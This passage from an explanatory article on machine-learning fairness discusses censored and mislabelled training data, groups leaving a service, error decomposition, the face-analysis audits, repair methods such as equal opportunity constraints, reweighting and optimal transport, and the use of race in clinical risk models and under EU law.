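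The reversed score shows a limit of their own definitions. Half of each group is qualified, so the groups really are equal, and the employer accepts half of each. By the theorem, this rule doesn't discriminate, although it is wrong about every member of the minority. The formal measure of structural bias can detect a test that lowers a whole group's scores, but it misses the reversal because it compares whole groups, and both are half high and half low in their real traits and in their scores.

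Friedler and colleagues class the 2012 framework with work that assumes accurate records. They reason that its metric measures distances between real traits, which nobody can know unless the records reflect them or someone supplies the missing link between records and traits. The second possibility deserves more weight, because Dwork and colleagues wanted people who knew both cultures to supply that link. Such knowledge is enough in the example, where a score and a group together reveal who is qualified, but it would not be enough for the tenants, because their rent payments are not in the loan files.

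Accurate records can also mislead. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate survey of American family wealth would show large racial gaps, because redlining kept Black families from buying homes in wealthier neighbourhoods. Measuring wealth more precisely would not make it a measure of how well people manage money.

A method that corrects decisions using recorded data has the same limitation. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents such a method and acknowledges that it undoes harm from systematic measurement errors only if the recorded outcomes it uses as ground truth are close to reality.

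### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Correct labels can still mislead if past decisions determined who got into the data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants miss their hearings only if it releases them. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) call such data censored and study what happens when an engineer uses only these records to correct a classifier for fairness.

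Suppose that creditworthy people in groups S and T have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the past, a lender approved members of T who scored above 0.2 and members of S who scored above 0.6. It now wants to be fair by accepting 75% of creditworthy people in each group. Based on its records, it sets the cutoff at 0.4 for T and 0.7 for S. But the records leave out the creditworthy people it used to refuse, so the new cutoffs accept 60% of all creditworthy applicants in T and only 30% in S.

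The lender knew about the bias, used group membership and satisfied equal opportunity on its own data, yet it still accepts good borrowers from T at twice the rate of those from S. Kallus and Zhou call the remaining gap residual unfairness. They proved that, under conditions this example meets, if the old policy gave a group less benefit of the doubt, the gap continues to harm that group. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the corrected classifiers were always harsher on the disadvantaged group than classifiers corrected with data on all applicants.

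They also tested the idea on stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model on recorded stops to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon, then adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in those records. They estimated that, across the city's whole population, it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. A stricter adjustment, which also equalised the share of armed people the model missed, narrowed the range to 15–22%.

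The police kept no records of people they didn't stop, so the citywide figures are estimates. Kallus and Zhou used census data to correct for precinct and race. They assumed that within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped resembled everyone else in features such as the reasons for suspicion. That is a strong assumption, since officers presumably stopped people who looked more suspicious to them.

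Censoring can even make awareness of group membership harmful. If the employer in the earlier example has only ever hired high scorers, its records contain 475 qualified people from the majority and 25 unqualified people from the minority. Every label is correct. A classifier that receives group membership will learn that majority hires succeed and minority hires fail, and it will reject the whole minority, continuing the careless company's self-fulfilling prophecy. Its error rate on the records falls from 5% to zero. The minority's 25 qualified people all have low scores, so they never appear in the data.

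### Groups that leave

Past decisions can also change who uses a system later. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider services such as speech recognition, where people who get poor results may stop using the system. They then stop providing data, so the next version may serve their group even worse.

In their model, the number of users from a group in the next round is

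(current users × the share who stay) + newcomers.

Suppose the share of a group's members who stay each round equals the classifier's accuracy for that group. If the error rate is constant at e, the group's size settles at 1/e times the number of newcomers per round. That is twice the number of newcomers at an error rate of 50%, and 20 times at 5%.

The model predicts a rapid decline in the minority's share of users when applied to the reversed score. Suppose a service gains 950 majority and 50 minority users in every round and makes errors for every minority user. In the tenth round, it has 9,500 majority users but still only 50 minority users, because those from earlier rounds have left. The minority's share and the overall error rate have both fallen from 5% to about 0.5%. A company that watches only the overall error rate would think its service had improved tenfold.

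The process can begin even when neither group is a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that started with equal numbers, with similarly high accuracy for both. Chance gave one group slightly fewer users, and each retrained classifier then favoured the other group a little more. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from the smaller group.

The evidence from people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues built text autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers, who each retyped ten tweets in African-American or Standard-American English. For the African-American tweets, they estimated that about 70% of users would keep using a system trained in the ordinary way. But they relied on what workers said they would do after one session, and simulated the later rounds. They assigned each worker a dialect, which many may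 not have spoken. Their model of users leaving fits services that people can easily abandon, but not risk scores, which defendants can't opt out of.

Neither kind of awareness stops this decline. The Lipschitz condition does not account for whether users stay. A company that measures each group's error rate can notice the problem, but if it waits to act, it will have fewer examples for learning a better rule. Some retraining methods, including one from Hashimoto and colleagues, are designed to prevent the decline.

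### What the 2012 framework promised

Dwork and colleagues proposed a constraint on a vendor that applies once someone has worked out who is similar to whom. They call the similarity metric "(hypothetical)" in their abstract, and they never claimed that a metric would repair bad data.

The reversed score is a numerical version of Dwork and colleagues' own example of talented students in two cultures, so it isn't a counterexample to their work either. In the abstract of the published version, they write that treating similar people similarly "requires understanding of sub cultures of the population".

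A constraint can also be useful when meeting it would greatly reduce accuracy. Without the correct metric, the employer loses only 5% of its accuracy by misjudging the whole minority, and it may not think that worth fixing. When the metric is enforced, the employer loses 50% if it relies on the score alone, so it has a strong reason to find out what the score means in the minority or to look for a better feature. This works only if a regulator has the correct metric and enforces it for every pair.

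The defence is weaker for distances between groups. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that these may be less reliable than distances within a group, but their procedure for fair affirmative action still uses them to choose the minority's stand-ins. In the example, the distances within the minority are the same whether its low scorers get low-scoring or high-scoring stand-ins, so only the distances between groups can determine which stand-ins are right. If the data owner bases those distances on the scores, every qualified member of the minority gets an unqualified stand-in, and the employer keeps misjudging all 50.

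Critics call different things insufficient. Hashimoto and colleagues object to the 2012 framework itself because it needs a fixed distance that is hard to define for real tasks. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Villeneuve dispute the broader idea that clever enough methods and enough data can overcome discrimination. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues criticize efforts to reduce bias for often amounting to no more than enforcing an arbitrarily chosen measure of fairness. They want engineers to examine the many design choices made before and after training, including what goes into the data.

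## Which repairs for poor representation work?

An engineer who knows that a classifier serves a group badly still has to find out why, because a repair that works for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features, because people with identical files can have different outcomes. Bias, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, arises when the model's usual prediction, across many possible training samples, differs from the best one. Variance is the error that comes from the luck of a particular sample. For two groups, 0 and 1, the difference in error rates is then

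gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

A gap in bias calls for a better model, a gap in variance for more examples, and a gap in noise for better features. In the earlier example of the reversed score, the whole gap is bias, because score and group together are enough to identify who is qualified, but the employer's rule ignores group. For reliable tenants without loan records, the problem is noise, which a lender can reduce by recording rent payments. When an engineer has to learn from five low scorers in the minority, the problem is variance.

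Suppose 90% of applicants with a certain file are qualified, in both groups. The best prediction is to accept them all, which is wrong 10% of the time. With plenty of majority examples, training always finds this rule. With few minority examples, it finds the rule in 80% of samples and the opposite rule in the other 20%. The minority's average error rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. More minority examples would close the gap of 16 percentage points, but only a new feature could reduce the 10% that both groups would still have. (For right-or-wrong predictions, the exact formula gives weights to the parts, because an unlucky rule is sometimes right by accident. In this case, variance contributes 20 points to the minority's error and noise only 6.)

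Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between the groups, a model can equalise their average error rates only by using new information or by making worse predictions than it could. Many fairness methods make predictions worse in this way. However, noise is hard to estimate when the data include many features for each person, and the analysis assumes that the labels are correct.

### Collecting more examples

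Chen and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the Adult income dataset without using sex as an input. The models missed 39% of high-income men and 45% of high-income women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced this kind of gap between men and women by 40%.

They also estimated the effect of even more data. In their experiments, a group's error rate followed a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the error rate approaches δ. With unlimited data of the same kind, they expected the gap between groups to be about four percentage points for missed high earners and eight for false alarms. The false-alarm gap was already about eight points, so more data would hardly change it.

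One way to look for missing features is to compare error rates within occupations. Among managers and executives, one income classifier missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The recorded features may explain male managers' salaries better than female managers' salaries, in which case dividing "manager" into finer categories could help.

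A group's size was a poor guide to how well a model served it when Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up 3.4% of the total and white patients made up 71%. In preliminary tests on their tasks, fitting a separate model for each group raised the error rates of both groups, because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

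### Removing a group from the training data

Chen and colleagues added examples from all groups. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed the data for one group at a time, which separates the effect of having few examples from the effect of wrong labels.

They used five datasets of records and two of medical images. Two of the record datasets, Adult and COMPAS, appeared above. The other three cover violent crime in US communities (Crime), census data on employment (Folktables) and loan applications (German). The images are chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. The researchers trained logistic regression and two other standard models on the records, and neural networks on the images. They left the protected attribute out of the inputs.

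One set of experiments removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Another kept the group but changed 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative. A positive label meant an outcome that brings resources or leniency, such as a good credit record, no reoffending or a disease that needs treatment. Both sets changed only the data used to build the models. The test data remained a random sample of the original, so that the changes would not also distort the test results. Each experiment was repeated ten times.

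The table gives the average equal opportunity gap, which is the share of the advantaged group's positive cases that the model recognised minus the same share for the disadvantaged group. The figures for records come from logistic regression. The last column measures how well the remaining features predict group membership, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect proxies.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Proxy strength |
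|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried or divorced people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
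| NIH X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing a whole group from the training data clearly widened the gap only for women in Adult and in the X-rays. Even in Adult, removing 80% of the women, which still left well over a thousand to learn from, raised the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09. Wrong labels did far more damage. Relabelling a fifth of high-earning women as low earners widened the gap as much as removing every woman.

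Ceccon and colleagues conclude that leaving a group out of the training data may be better than including it with slightly biased labels. This was true of unmarried and divorced people in the Adult dataset. Their gap was 0.29 when training excluded them and 0.43 when it included them with a fifth of their positive labels reversed. But excluding them also gave a smaller gap than including them with intact labels. Only 7% of them earned over $50,000, compared with 45% of married people, so training only on married people probably made the model more likely to predict a high income for anyone. In the other comparisons, the difference between leaving the group out and including it with mildly biased labels was no larger than the variation between training runs.

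### What proxies do to wrong labels

A model can wrongly learn that women don't earn much only if it can identify women. The Adult dataset has strong proxies for sex, so when Ceccon and colleagues relabelled all its high-earning women as low earners, the share of high-earning women that the model classified correctly fell from 53% to 5%. The share for men stayed at about 60%.

COMPAS has only weak proxies for race, so the model couldn't separate defendants with wrong labels from the rest, and it predicted reoffending more often for everybody. Among people who didn't reoffend, its predictions were originally correct for 85% of white defendants and 68% of Black defendants. After the relabelling, these figures fell to 22% and 7%. The gap narrowed only from 17 percentage points to 15, although the model had become nearly useless for both groups. One of the other models predicted that every defendant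 would reoffend, which reduces the equal opportunity gap to zero.

When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one by one, wrong labels had less effect on the gap. In a separate test on the original labels, removing just the strongest proxy for marital status in Adult greatly reduced the gaps in equal opportunity and statistical parity. The same step hardly helped in Folktables, where the proxies were already weak. These results give some reason to hide group membership more thoroughly when the labels are biased against the group. But the COMPAS result suggests that the errors may then spread to everyone instead of disappearing.

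### How far the finding extends

The small effect of removing a group has two possible explanations. The same patterns may hold in both groups, so that the majority's examples are enough, or the model may be unable to learn from the minority's examples even when it has them. The reversed score is an example of the second. A rule that uses only the score has an equal opportunity gap of 1 whether or not the training data include the minority. By Ceccon and colleagues' measure, underrepresentation would seem harmless here, but a model that also uses group membership would need correctly labelled minority examples to classify everyone correctly.

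None of the models in these experiments used the protected attribute, so the experiments can't show how much the missing examples would have helped models that did. Strong proxies partly make up for the attribute's absence, especially in random forests. On the Adult dataset, random forests depended more than logistic regression on having women in the training data, and removing the women raised the forests' gap from 0.10 to 0.30.

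The experiments also covered only the range from a group's original share down to zero, so they don't show what would happen if someone collected many more examples than the dataset contains. The test data were unbiased only in the sense that the researchers hadn't damaged them. If arrest records already overstate reoffending among Black defendants, as Ceccon and colleagues suggest such records can, the COMPAS test data contain the same error.

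They warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group for testing first, since a model's mistakes about the group can't be detected without it.

### What happened with face analysis

Face-analysis software is the best-known case of a large gap in error rates that later shrank. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified the members' skin types. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

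Such a gap could easily go unnoticed on older test sets. In one of them, Adience, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. A product that misclassified 34.7% of these women and nobody else would have an error rate of 1.5% on Adience, but 7.4% on the new set, where they make up 21.3% of the people.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after the original results, which named the companies, became public. All three companies had released new versions. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups defined by sex and skin type.

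| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies didn't have to trade accuracy for fairness. They hadn't received the test photographs, so they probably didn't just fit their products to the test.

Publicity seems to have given the three companies named in the original study a reason to act. Amazon and Kairos, which the study hadn't named, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the retest. This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured their products in 2017 and those products may have been improving too. The three named companies got very different results after the same publicity, so the size of each improvement must have depended on what the company changed. Raji and Buolamwini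 tested the products from outside, so they couldn't separate the effect of new training photographs from that of a better model.

This history doesn't refute Ceccon and colleagues either. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the make-up of public test sets, not of the vendors' training data, so they didn't show that a shortage of photographs caused the errors. They mention another possible cause, that default camera settings suit lighter skin. A badly exposed photograph contains less information, and more photographs of the same quality wouldn't restore it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes unrepresentative training data as one of several causes of bias, and says the quantity of data makes it hard to control.

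Official tests since then suggest progress but do not show that the problem is solved. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the bias had decreased by 2022, but NIST found it hard to measure by how much. The agency now keeps a public leaderboard of demographic differences, which it explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025).

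The most recent evidence concerns software that estimates age. NIST published new results in May 2026, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both average errors and demographic disparities are falling among the newest algorithms. New versions can therefore improve accuracy and reduce disparities at the same time. But estimating age is a different task from guessing sex or recognising a face, so these results don't establish that the gap of 2018 has closed across the industry.

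### Constraints that compensate for wrong labels

*Recovering from Biased Data*, by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, explains how an equal opportunity constraint can compensate for biased labels. It considers a group A with correct records and a disadvantaged group B in which some positive examples are missing, some are mislabelled as negative, or both.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B. The best possible rule accepts the half of each group above a cutoff and misjudges 10% of the people on each side of it. Of B's 100 qualified people, 90 are above the cutoff. The records label a random 60% of B's qualified people as unqualified, so they show only 36 qualified people and 64 unqualified ones above B's cutoff. A classifier trained on these records in the ordinary way therefore learns to reject everyone in B.

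An engineer can check equal opportunity only against the recorded labels, and the best rule passes that check. It accepts 360 of A's 400 qualified people and 36 of the 40 people in B recorded as qualified, or 90% of each. Random mislabelling removes the same proportion of qualified people above and below the cutoff, so it doesn't change this rate.

| Rule | Errors according to the records | True errors | Passes equal opportunity on the records |
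|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 148 | 100 | Yes |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 120 | 180 | No |
| Reject everyone | 440 | 500 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 560 | 500 | Yes |

Without the constraint, training produces the second rule, which has the fewest recorded errors. The constraint excludes that rule, because a classifier that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, and A is so large that this adds far too many errors. The best rule then has the fewest recorded errors, and true errors fall from 180 to 100.

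Under the theorem, the constraint recovers the best rule if group B makes up at most a third of the population and that rule is wrong less than 25% of the time. This holds however many of B's positive labels are wrong or missing, as long as some correct ones remain.

Other constraints can fail on the same data. Equalised odds also requires equal rates of false acceptance. The best rule accepts 64 of the 160 people in B who are recorded as unqualified, or 40%, but only 10% of those in A. Equalised odds therefore rules out the best rule, even though most of those 64 people are really qualified.

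*Recovering from Biased Data* also rejects statistical parity. Rejecting it is right when qualified members of B are missing from the data, because the best rule then accepts a smaller share of the B members who remain. It doesn't seem right when the only problem is wrong labels, because the best rule in the example still accepts half of each group and has the fewest recorded errors of the rules that satisfy parity.

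### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting makes some records count more in training without changing the records themselves. In the example, half of A's records are positive, but only 40 of B's 200 are. If each positive record in B counts four times, B has equal weighted numbers of positives and negatives, as A does. Above B's cutoff there are then 144 weighted positives and 64 negatives, and below it there are 16 and 96. The trained classifier therefore accepts people above the cutoff and rejects those below, which is the best rule.

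Reweighting can fail where equal opportunity succeeds. Suppose group B has 30 qualified and 90 unqualified people, and the features separate them perfectly. The records omit 60 of the unqualified people and mislabel 15 of the qualified ones as unqualified. This leaves 15 positives and 45 negatives, the same proportion as before, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the 30 qualified people are now labeled negative, and one more wrong label among them would make training reject the whole group.

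The equal opportunity theorem and the results on reweighting are proofs that assume unlimited data and two equally qualified groups. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so giving women's positive records enough weight to match the men's would treat the whole difference as an error in the records. The mislabelling also has to be random among a group's qualified people. In the earlier example of the managers' records it isn't, so the wrong rule satisfies the constraint.

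*Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes related methods that change the data more directly. One ranks people by how likely they are to belong to the opposite class and relabels those at the top. Another duplicates some records and drops others, which suits algorithms that can't handle weights. Duplication helps when training neglects a group, but it adds no information. If four of the minority's five low scorers in a sample happen to be unqualified, a hundred copies of the five will support the same wrong rule. A third method, FairGAN, trains a neural network to generate synthetic records when the original data are limited. Synthetic records can't reliably supply facts about a group that are missing from both the original data and the designer's assumptions.

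### Moving the groups' features together

Repair by optimal transport changes the features instead of the labels. It uses the mathematics behind the Earthmover distance to move two groups' distributions to a common one with the least total movement. Zehlike and colleagues applied this method to scores. Other researchers apply it to training data, so that any model later trained on the data receives features that reveal less about group membership.

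Repair by optimal transport requires an estimate of each group's distribution, and these estimates are poor for small groups. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, deal with this by collecting records from each subgroup until another record barely changes the estimate of that subgroup's distribution. They then calculate how to move the subgroups' distributions to the midpoint between them, and they can apply the same moves to records that weren't used in the calculation.

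They tested this on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and compared people with similar levels of education, so the repair doesn't try to remove differences between men and women that education explains. The figures below show how much of the original dependence on sex remained in each feature. A value of 0 means none remained, and a value above 1 means the repair increased the dependence.

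| Feature | Older method, records used for learning | New method, records used for learning | New method, new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.137 |
| Capital gains | 0.222 | 0.137 | 0.210 |
| Capital losses | 3.106 | 0.564 | 0.302 |

On new records, which the older method can't repair, the new one removed between 70% and 86% of the dependence. In simulations, it worked about equally well whether the rarer class made up half of the population or 2.5%. But this robustness came from collecting enough data on every subgroup. When Langbridge and colleagues left out the stopping rule and kept each subgroup's natural share, the repair was much worse.

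The figures measure how much the features depend on sex, not how many errors a classifier makes with them. Giving everyone the same features would remove all dependence, but it would also destroy all useful information. Langbridge and colleagues therefore also measure how much the repair distorts the data. In another simulation, their method removed more dependence than an earlier method but distorted the data more. The method doesn't correct labels, and it wouldn't fix the reversed score, because the two groups' scores already have the same distribution.

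### Learning a fair representation

In 2013, Zemel and colleagues, including Dwork and Pitassi, proposed a method that learns new features instead of moving the old ones. Shahbazi and colleagues explain that this intermediate representation, unlike the 2012 linear program, also works for people who weren't in the training data. The representation should preserve as much of the data as possible while hiding whether someone belongs to the protected group. Training balances three quantities: how far the representation departs from statistical parity, how much of the original data it loses, and how badly it predicts the labels.

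Whether the method repairs the bias depends on whether its designer gives more weight to prediction or to preserving the data, as the reversed score again shows. Suppose the representation is a single yes-or-no feature, and the method may use group membership to calculate it. Copying the score loses nothing and satisfies parity, but predictions from the copy are wrong for the whole minority. Reversing the minority's scores also satisfies parity and predicts everyone's qualification correctly, but anyone who tries to recover the original scores from the result will be wrong about the whole minority. If the labels are wrong, giving more weight to prediction could favour the wrong option.

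Later methods gave the representation different goals. Shahbazi and colleagues describe iFair, which aims for individual fairness without being tied to a particular later use of the data. Another method, by Lahoti and colleagues, starts from a network that links equally deserving people. It learns a representation that reflects both these links and similarities in the data, so experts don't have to put a number on the distance between each pair of people. The people who draw the links can connect the minority's qualified low scorers to the majority's qualified high scorers, but only if they already know who is qualified.

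## When should a system take group membership into account?

Almost every repair for poor representation, from equal opportunity constraints to reweighting, requires knowing who belongs to the group. An engineer has to work out a classifier's error rate for each group even to conclude that it needs no repair.

Using group membership to test a system is different from using it to decide about people. Suppose a bank asks 5,000 past borrowers for their ethnic origin and finds that its model gives low scores to many reliable borrowers in one group. It then retrains the model, which still uses only income and payment history to score applicants. The bank has used ethnic origin for testing, and perhaps for training, but not for deciding new applications. If the bank instead sets a lower cutoff for members of the group, it has to ask every applicant for their ethnic origin, and two people with the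 same income and payment history can get different answers. Many people who accept the test would object to the separate cutoff.

### Training with membership and hiding it afterwards

One popular compromise is to use group membership during training, to bring the groups' acceptance rates closer together, but not as an input to the finished classifier. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes, after the US legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including decisions based openly on a protected characteristic and the deliberate use of proxies. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group without justification. A classifier that doesn't take group membership as an input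 and accepts the groups at similar rates seems to avoid both kinds of discrimination.

As with fairness through blindness, hiding membership makes no difference if the other features reveal it completely. If z is a person's group, x their other features, and g a calculation that recovers z from x, then the rule f(x, g(x)) gives everyone the same answer as f(x, z). Lipton and colleagues think a court should be no less suspicious of a rule that infers membership from other features than of one that uses it directly.

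When the proxies are only partial, the compromise can be worse than using membership openly. Lipton and colleagues show this with invented data on 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averages 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also have longer hair, which never affected hiring.

An ordinary classifier trained on these records matched 96% of the hiring decisions in the test data and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. An existing method that equalises the rates without giving the classifier the applicants' sex raised this figure to 105%, but accuracy fell to 74%. Because it lacked that information, the classifier relied on hair length. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it accepted some less experienced men with long hair. These cases were clear-cut, since the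 formula that generated the data gave an applicant with 12 years of experience a 99% chance of being hired and one with 9 years a 5% chance.

If a similarity metric counts only experience, two equally experienced women are at distance zero, so a classifier that chooses between them by hair length violates the Lipschitz condition. A lower cutoff for all women would also violate it, because it would treat some men and women with the same experience differently. But it would never prefer a less experienced woman to a more experienced one.

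Lipton and colleagues proved that using a separate cutoff for each group is the most accurate way to reach any given pair of acceptance rates. The employer estimates each applicant's probability of being a good hire and accepts those above their group's cutoff. Once the number of women to accept is fixed, the employer makes the fewest errors by choosing the women with the highest probabilities. If one woman has a 90% chance of being a good hire and another has a 30% chance, accepting the first and rejecting the second gives an average of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 correct decisions out of two. Accepting the second instead because she has longer hair gives an average of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

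An employer that uses separate cutoffs can also guarantee that no woman loses a job she would otherwise have got, by never raising the women's cutoff. The hidden-membership method offers no such guarantee. Lipton and colleagues tested it on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features, such as country and field of interest, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The method changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including 5 women whose files resembled those of typical male applicants.

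Five women is a small number, and most of the people who lost a place were men, as the method intended. The two methods' limits are stronger evidence. Before any correction, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The hidden-membership method could raise it to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a loss in accuracy of less than 1%. On the Adult income data, the hidden-membership method left women's rate of positive predictions at 29% of men's, slightly below the 31% of an ordinary classifier, while separate cutoffs reached 53% with the same accuracy.

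Hiding membership also gives companies a bad incentive. They can get closer to equal rates by collecting features that reveal sex, even if those features don't help predict job performance.

The theorem assumes that the employer knows everyone's probability of success. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of this probability can be poor when the data represent a group badly. With the reversed score, for example, a separate cutoff would still accept the minority's unqualified members first.

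### Race in medical formulas

A feature's meaning can differ between groups because an institution records it less reliably for one of them. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* by predicting who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Their data covered 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White. Doctors often screen people earlier or more frequently if a close relative has had cancer, but this relies on patients knowing their family's history and being asked about it.

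The records appeared to be worse for Black participants. Only 5.9% of them reported a relative with colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants developed the disease slightly more often. They also answered "don't know" more often (7.2% against 4.4%). *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found similar differences by race, ethnicity, sex and language in the health records of 522,105 primary care patients.

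Zink and colleagues built one model without race and another in which the importance of family history depends on race, which is also included as a predictor. The table shows the odds of cancer each model predicts, relative to those of an otherwise identical White person with no known family history.

| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1 | 1 |
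| White, known family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, known family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race gives family history the same weight for everyone, which is too little for White participants and too much for Black participants. It also underestimates the risk of Black participants who report no affected relative. Adding race as a separate input would have corrected this underestimate, but family history would still have had the same weight for everyone.

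Including race changed who would be prioritized for screening. It raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Zink and colleagues also found increases in the top quarter, tenth and hundredth. The model with race predicted probabilities that matched actual cancer rates better in both groups, but its ability to rank patients by risk hardly improved, from 0.606 to 0.613 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

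The improvement in the probabilities doesn't depend on why family history predicted so little for Black participants. Zink and colleagues consider underreporting an important reason, and their result held when they accounted for income, education and insurance. But random underreporting could explain only a small part of the difference. Suppose an affected relative multiplies everyone's odds by 1.74, as it did for White participants in a simpler model, and half of the Black participants with such a relative didn't report it. Only about 6% of the Black participants recorded as having no family history would then be recorded wrongly, and the multiplier for Black participants would still be about 1.66. The simpler model's estimate was 0.98, with a plausible range of 0.72 to 1.29, so false reports or differences unrelated to the records must also have contributed.

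The larger share of Black participants in the high-risk half probably also comes more from the 1.38 in the table than from family history, since 94% of Black participants had no known family history. Zink and colleagues think the 1.38 reflects several causes, including unequal access to care and screening.

The use of race in medical formulas has a bad record, which explains much of the opposition to it. A standard formula for kidney function raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. If a hospital put patients on its transplant list once their estimate fell to 20, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have been recorded at about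 21 and had to wait.

Some objections to using race apply even when a formula is accurate. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the concern that doctors would judge individuals by the average of their racial group, and that a social category would come to look like a biological cause. Some institutions have removed race from existing formulas for such reasons, but removing it can reduce accuracy, as it did in the diabetes model.

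The worry about averages applies to the cancer model. A Black patient who knows her family's history well and reports that her mother had colorectal cancer gets almost no increase in predicted risk, because other people's reports were uninformative. If a clinic recorded how much each patient knows about their relatives, the model could weight each report by its reliability. Zink and colleagues also regard better medical data as the real goal and the adjustment as a way to cope with existing data.

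Race can be worth including when it makes predictions match outcomes better in every group, but only if those outcomes measure the right thing. In the health care programmes that selected patients by predicted cost, they did not. Adding race to a cost model would probably have lowered Black patients' priority even further, while making the cost predictions more accurate.

### European law on sensitive data

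An engineer in the European Union who wants to test a model for racial bias faces two conflicting duties. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and correct it. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and education. But data protection law generally forbids processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems.

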